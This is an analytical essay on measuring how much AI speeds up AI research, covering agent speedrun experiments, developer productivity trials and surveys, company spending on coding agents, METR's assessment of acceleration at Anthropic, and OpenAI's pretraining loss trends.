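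The repeated runs are essential. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a single long run in which the agent's discoveries came from six early hypotheses, followed by a long plateau. With only one run, the researchers can't tell whether the agent had exhausted the good designs or become too cautious. They say that comparing the agent with a matched human researcher would be expensive but would do the most to strengthen or overturn their claims.

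The problem should also be new. When METR started agents from a speedrun record set in 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had found after that record. A new dataset and a secret target would help, although a model could still use everything it learned from published research. A new problem also has no history of human progress to compare against, so the laboratory would have to pay people to work on it from the same starting point.

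*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula of this kind to the work of AI research agents. With N agents working in parallel for time t, the score is

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and β here is unrelated to the β in Jones's equation. Suppose β is 1 and one agent scores 50. Eight agents would then score 76 in the same time, and 64 agents would score 86. A laboratory could use such a formula to decide whether to run more agents or run them for longer. But the researchers chose a formula that levels off at 100, so the fit can't show whether improvement in training methods would level off too. The formula also predicts a score rather than algorithmic efficiency.

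### The same task for successive models

Another experiment would give each new generation of models the same research task and budget. This would help measure how research effort responds to capability, the least certain factor in the feedback strength. Researchers could check whether a model that scores one ECI point higher than its predecessor reaches the same improvement for about 15 per cent less money, which is close to the reduction the earlier calculation requires.

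The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Agents may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting values of the parameters and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on this for two weeks in May, using about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. Opus got the count down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

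For the later test, Prime Intellect cut off internet access because agents had focused too much on existing entries. The original method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best result for each of 18 models, from 153 runs in all. These are some of them:

| Model | Gap to human record closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
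|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |

Opus 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap in a day as Opus 4.8 did, which is a large improvement between related models. It also got about as far in one day as GPT-5.6 Sol did in six. Fable 5's lead is harder to interpret because it was only five percentage points ahead of Opus 5 after 24 hours, and much of its later advantage may come from running three times as long.

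The scaffold also affects the results. Kimi K3 closed 52 per cent of the gap in Prime Intellect's own scaffold but 46 per cent in another. Since the table shows only each model's best run, luck may explain some of the differences. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, so better models may be getting faster at finding and combining known ideas. A test for the self-improvement loop would also need to record the cost of each run so that researchers could compare models at equal spending.

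In this experiment, each model works on someone else's code, so the results can't show whether one generation's discoveries make the next generation better. Weco tried to measure this for scaffolds with its ignition test.

### Asking managers

The easiest method Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could do this in an afternoon. If managers said that doubling either one alone would add little progress, but doubling both would double it, that would suggest labour and compute are strong complements.

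Managers know where their teams are waiting for chips and where they lack ideas, but wanting a larger budget may bias their answers. As in the experiment with human teams, answers about a doubling would hardly distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2. Managers would have to imagine a hundredfold increase, and they would be guessing because they have never seen one.

None of these studies would show whether the discoveries work at full scale. Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how well improvements in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. They acknowledge that a test at the scale of leading models needs as much compute as training such a model, so only a handful of companies could run it.

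### Figures that companies could publish

Companies already have much of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like to see:

| Requested figure | What it would help estimate | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Efficiency gains at several scales | How gains depend on the size of a training run | Academic experiments on small models |
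| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth of human research effort | Total headcounts |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and year | Importance of experimental compute | Estimates for a few companies |
| Spending on AI research workers, by research area and year | Importance of AI labour | OpenAI's hundredfold rise in six months, without the starting share |
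| Total research spending and an index of input prices | Growth of total research effort | Some spending on research compute |
| Randomised tests of more capable models | Response of research effort to capability | Surveys of how productive people feel |
| Results per dollar for people, agents and mixed teams on real training problems | The curves themselves | METR's estimates for the speedrun |

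The price index is necessary because spending depends on input prices as well as the amount of research. If a company's spending triples while the average price of its inputs falls by a fifth, its research effort has grown 3.75-fold. No standard index fits AI research, where chips quickly get cheaper but wages don't, so the authors ask each company to construct its own.

Very little of this has appeared since they published the list in September 2026. The most useful addition is OpenAI's November record of pretraining loss for 13 of its models, which covers a period when outside estimates are poor. Researchers would also need each model's training compute to calculate algorithmic efficiency from it. OpenAI's figures on how often its agents complete research tasks help measure what AI can do, but they don't include the cost or the resulting gain in efficiency.

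Companies have reason to keep these figures private, since a rival could use them to plan its own research. But they could publish growth rates and shares instead of absolute amounts. That would be enough to estimate the return to research, which depends only on growth rates, as long as every company counted the same things.

### A separate law for each mechanism

Better code is only one way for AI to improve AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a survey written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three mechanisms by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the design of AI systems, such as their code and chips. "Memetic" improvement produces proofs, tools or training data that later systems can reuse. In "cooperative" improvement, specialised agents free up resources, and the group invests these in more agents and further specialisation.

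They call for researchers to measure each mechanism's current effect, establish a scaling law for it and use that law in forecasts. Ideally, researchers could use the early part of a self-improvement curve to predict when it will level off and at what performance.

Separate laws make sense because each mechanism could stop producing gains for a different reason. Code improvements may need ever larger experiments, while training data made by AI may degrade without reliable checks. A group of agents may gain little from specialisation if they are all copies of one model. The mechanisms also affect one another, so the laws could not be added up. For example, a better architecture might learn more from the same data.

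*From AGI to ASI* sets this out as a research agenda but does not specify the units or experiments for each law. The speedrun shows that early data can be misleading. Extrapolating from its first $50,000 of work would have put the cost of each further 1 per cent gain at about $200, less than a tenth of the later price.

### Are discoveries too irregular?

A scaling law may be impossible if progress depends on rare breakthroughs. In matrix multiplication, for example, the best proven upper bound on how fast the work grows with matrix size had an exponent of 2.81 in 1969 and 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 reduced it by only 0.0024 in total, according to METR. The leaderboard of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed portion of Wikipedia, has not changed since October 2023. A curve fitted to a few years of either record would have been little use for predicting the next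 few.

The speedrun has had lulls too. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds within three months. But over the longer period METR studied, many small gains added up to fairly regular progress, and no single record after January 2025 contributed more than 8 per cent.

Irregular discoveries can still follow a law on average. If each hour of research has the same small chance of producing a breakthrough, doubling the hours doubles the expected number, even though nobody can predict when the next one will come. It is hard to collect enough breakthroughs to measure this rate well. If they arrive independently, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 25 per cent with 16 breakthroughs and about 70 per cent with two.

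A law for small improvements to a known method therefore seems achievable, at least for training runs that are cheap to repeat. A law for leading models would be harder to establish. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes accounted for most of the historical gain at large scale, which is far too few to show how the chance of finding another depends on research effort. A curve fitted to the steady progress between such changes could be accurate for years and still fail to predict the next change as important as the Transformer.

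## How much AI speeds up the people who build AI

AI companies mostly have people and agents work together, so the effect of better models on research effort depends on how much more those people get done. Researchers call the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's output "uplift". With an uplift of two, a researcher does in one day what would take two days without AI.

No leading AI company has published a randomised study measuring how much AI speeds up its own researchers. The best-designed studies cover other programmers. The figures from inside the companies come from surveys, counts of code and spending on agents.

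### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

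The developers described each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a job into more pieces, as they could in a study that counts lines of code or code changes.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

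Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking or cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

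Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to newer models, smaller projects or unfamiliar code. The models in the study are now long out of date. The finding that matters most today is the gap of about 40 percentage points between skilled people's estimates of their own speed and their measured speed, because so much of the later evidence is self-reported.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

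METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 per cent slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

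A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a speedup of about 2.1 times. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial measures a saving of only 10 per cent.

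METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning fixed tasks instead of letting participants choose. Its pilot compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 so that nobody had to work without AI, but this design measures only the gain from one model to the next.

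### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The company's leaders have quoted 90 per cent or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code that are never merged.

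The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how fast the work goes. A team that merged 1,000 lines a week before using Claude could still merge 1,000 lines a week with Claude writing 800 of them. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

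If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code and each engineer's total output is eight times what it was, the other 20 per cent is 1.6 times what an engineer used to produce, even though engineers are hardly typing more than before. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes automatically generated files, so the counts are only a rough guide to who wrote what.

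Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so it didn't gain four years of an engineer's normal work.

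### When half of the work becomes ten times faster

Even if every line were valuable, writing eight times as much code would speed up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five for coding and five for choosing the experiment, interpreting the results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes half an hour and the whole project takes 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

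In general, if coding is a share f of the work and becomes g times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/g)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company has responded with an automated reviewer. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the website of Anthropic's chatbot. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

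The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when coding is faster, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of running the one careful experiment they previously had time for. The benefit depends on how well code can replace the other work, which economists again describe with an elasticity of substitution. The following table uses the same production function as the earlier one for labour and compute, with equal weights. It assumes that coding becomes ten times faster and that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

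| Elasticity between code and other work | Time spent coding | Code produced | Research produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 91% | 18 times | 5.5 times |

Shifting to work that AI makes much faster raises the uplift above 1.8, but it raises the amount of code much more. The shift also makes people's impressions of their own speed misleading. For example, a researcher who used to spend 40 hours a week on core work might now spend 30 hours on it, at the old speed, and ten hours using AI to make dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 230 hours without AI, which looks like a speed-up of almost six times. But if an hour of making dashboards by hand is worth a tenth of an hour of core work, the week's output is worth 50 hours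 of core work, and the real uplift is 1.25.

### Kwa's case for an uplift above two

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal view, works backwards from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to the research it implies. In the simplest version, the elasticity is one and

U = Q^f

where U is the uplift, Q is the increase in code, and f is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa takes f to be one half, about the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then √8, or 2.83.

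The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would have little use for extra code, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding became about 23 times faster. They would spend 17 per cent of their time on it, and the uplift would be 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, extra code would be more useful, so coding would need to be only 4.8 times faster for the same increase. Researchers would spend 83 per cent of their time on it, and the uplift would be 2.91.

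The two effects almost cancel by coincidence. For elasticities near one, the change in uplift is proportional to −ln Q + (ln Q)²/2, which is zero when Q is e², or about 7.4, close to Anthropic's figure of 8. Kwa also points out that if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as in the 1.8-times example, the amount of code could at most double.

These estimates treat a new line of code as equal to an old one. When Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. A bigger problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with suitable data wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83, a middle value in that range, leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 1.8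 to 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. By the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of the code, and code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Kwa concedes that the code may also have become more bloated as people stopped reading it.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one statistic. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase is nearer to 2.5 times. The simplest formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa argues that people wouldn't choose to produce low-value code if it were worthless. Most of them get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so by his reasoning, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as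 much as an hour of the work they gave up for it. That minimum is very low, and it holds only if people allocate their time sensibly, which they may not do if they enjoy writing code with AI.

The estimate also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If the other half of the work became just 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Anthropic has some evidence that models can help with this other work. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model could therefore help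 researchers avoid some wrong turns, provided they could tell when to take its advice.

Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is the uplift for individual researchers, not for the overall pace of research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the pace of research rises roughly as labour to the power of 0.55, with compute accounting for the rest. Under that assumption, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. That may be why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace.

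### From written code to released software

Data on ordinary software developers give reason to doubt that much of the extra code becomes finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

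| Measure | After adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at every step towards a finished product. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741 per cent (a factor of 8.4), very close to the increase at Anthropic, while releases rose by 20 per cent.

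The finding is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and they checked that the method found no such effects for tools without AI. Any remaining bias of this kind would probably exaggerate the gains, so it wouldn't explain why releases rose so little.

They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. That figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's assumptions. In his model, it would mean that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times faster and took up only 1.5 per cent of researchers' time. It seems more likely that many of the extra lines of code are worth little, or that research at an AI company differs from work on public software projects.

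The second explanation has some merit. If a release contains more features than the last one, a count of releases would miss the improvement. Researchers can also learn from a quick experiment without polishing the code for others to use. But people still do the late stages of research, such as deciding which result deserves a larger trial.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

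### What researchers say about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work, such as dashboards, that they did only because they had AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

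Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could do four hours of work in every hour. Few people answering a quick poll are likely to have considered that comparison. The poll result matters because Cunningham and colleagues' earlier estimate of 9 per cent more research per ECI point assumes the fourfold gain. A twofold gain would reduce the estimate to 4.4 per cent.

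METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and about value, meaning how much more useful work people delivered. The median reported speed-up was 3 times, while the medians for three versions of the value question were between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect this gap if people had moved towards tasks that AI speeds up.

With one wording of the question, the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. But the 2025 trial found a slowdown at about the time when these respondents remember a gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were not a representative sample.

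METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for overconfidence, or overcorrected. METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR (2026) found a wider range of time savings, from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, in 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. METR treats these figures as an upper bound on productivity gains. They cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, including some that nobody would have done by hand.

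Anthropic has also used staff surveys as evidence about safety. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey of people using the model provided little evidence for this argument, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it fully.

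METR agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options.

Small samples are a serious problem when answers vary widely. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated productivity gains of between 30 and 700 per cent, with a mean of 152 per cent and a median of 100. If only one person answered 700, removing that answer would lower the mean to about 115 per cent. The later poll of 130 people reduces this error, but a larger sample doesn't help if most people overestimate their gains. METR therefore suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, since they may judge it less generously than the employees.

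### What OpenAI spends on agents

A company's spending on agents is a different kind of evidence, because the money could have gone to something else. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, according to Fortune (2026). That would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a large fraction of a researcher's cost, though it may also be paying to learn how to use them.

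Emberson reports for Epoch AI, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use, measured at the company's public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, $600 a day would become $38,400 within six months, so the growth must slow before long. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding agents is part of the same trend.

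None of these figures measures what the agents achieve. If research output had doubled while the compute used by agents grew a hundredfold, output would have risen only as the 0.15th power of that compute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI also counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. A day of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's, so this ratio doesn't mean that each researcher now does the work of four.

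The agents are becoming more reliable, which makes rising uplift plausible. OpenAI estimates that they finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, double the share in March, and that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). When an agent fails, however, someone has to notice and repair the work, which reduces the time saved.

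The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has also increased since January 2025 and reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This measures research more directly than a count of code does, but available compute grew over the same period. More compute would let each person run more experiments even without better agents, and OpenAI has not separated the two effects.

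## Whether progress has in fact sped up

If AI is speeding up research, new models should improve faster than they used to. Outsiders could check this in November 2026, when METR published a study of capability scores inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Both measures show progress speeding up, but the two companies' figures are hard to reconcile, and AI is only one of several possible causes of the speedup.

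### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

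The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the original analysis understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make those models a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

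Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them tracks broader usefulness. Anthropic's benchmarks are also saturating, so the newest scores are the least reliable.

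### One big jump or a faster pace

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and training a larger model can produce a big one-off gain. A feedback loop should instead keep progress fast after the jump.

A faster pace and a single jump can produce the same total gain over a year. AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If the pace had stayed at 15 and the first Mythos model had added a single jump of 14 points, the year's total would also be about 29.

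In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that data from public models alone could support that account, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the data points quite well. Two of the unreleased models on the chart share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current pace. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the chart contains fewer independent results than data points.

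### Crediting AI with 80 per cent

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is partly because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, so the 80 per cent applies only to why progress is still fast now. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for crediting AI.

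The figure can be read as AI's share of the extra speed. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that, or 80%. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. If the new pace is 1.4, the lower estimate, and AI's share is still 80%, AI multiplies the pace by only 1.3.

Even a factor of 1.6 would not mean that AI does the research alone. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

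Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. If chips are growing at the old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra rounds that speedup to between 2 and 3, which implies a 4- to 9-fold gain in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about 10-fold.

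Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but Kwa's estimate from the company's code was only about 2.5. Running Cotra's calculation backwards from 2.5 gives algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate when all developers' models are included. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026, and newer models may have raised the uplift. If they haven't raised it much, either the overall acceleration is smaller than 1.9 or AI is responsible for less of it than METR believes.

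### What readers cannot check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the rise in AECI but not the evidence about what caused it. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially valuable because they are half of the missing scaling law.

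Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check could have helped show what caused any speedup, since moving chips into capabilities research would speed up progress without any help from AI. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team was offered a job by Anthropic during the period and declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

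### Just under two in August

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR also read the private version, whose central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

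The wording matters because the company's safety threshold is itself a factor of two. With uncertainty as wide as in METR's later assessment, nobody can tell whether an estimate of 1.97 means the threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

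### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI's figures avoid one weakness of benchmarks, since loss doesn't saturate the way a test with a top score of 100 per cent does. On the fixed sample of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). More recent models are below 0.8, and OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 (2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

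Most of that improvement is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss of the released models, with a bend in February 2026. They left out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analyses.

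Two lines are a simplification. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, as much as the first line falls in more than three and a half years. The trend for OpenAI's models therefore looks like an early drop, a long plateau and a second drop. The contrast with 2026 would be smaller if the baseline were 2022 and early 2023, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Why loss should fall more slowly

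In an ordinary scaling law, L = E + k · C^(−α), multiplying compute C by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the gap between the loss L and its floor E. Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor each year, enough to remove a tenth of the gap. A gap of 0.40 then shrinks by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. A plot of loss against time should therefore level off, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

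The speed of the fall at any moment is

−dL/dt = α · g · (L − E)

where g is the growth rate of effective compute. The gap L − E is the same immediately before and after the bend. If α hasn't changed either, a fall 7.1 times as steep requires effective compute to grow 7.1 times as fast.

The significance of a sevenfold speed-up depends on how fast OpenAI's effective compute was growing before. If it had been doubling every year, it would now have to double about every seven weeks, which would be extraordinary. If it had been growing only 30 per cent a year, it would now grow about sixfold a year (1.3^7.1), which a company could achieve with larger training runs and ordinary research. The sevenfold figure therefore partly reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before 2026.

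### AI discoveries, more chips or a backlog

Better methods found by AI are one possible cause of the bend. The figures on agent spending show that OpenAI's use of coding agents grew enormously in 2026, and a strengthening self-improvement loop would make the curve steeper.

The timing makes AI a better explanation for the later part of the decline than for its start. Large training runs usually take three or four months, so for a model released in February or March 2026, OpenAI must have chosen the methods during 2025, when its agents were much less capable. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed.

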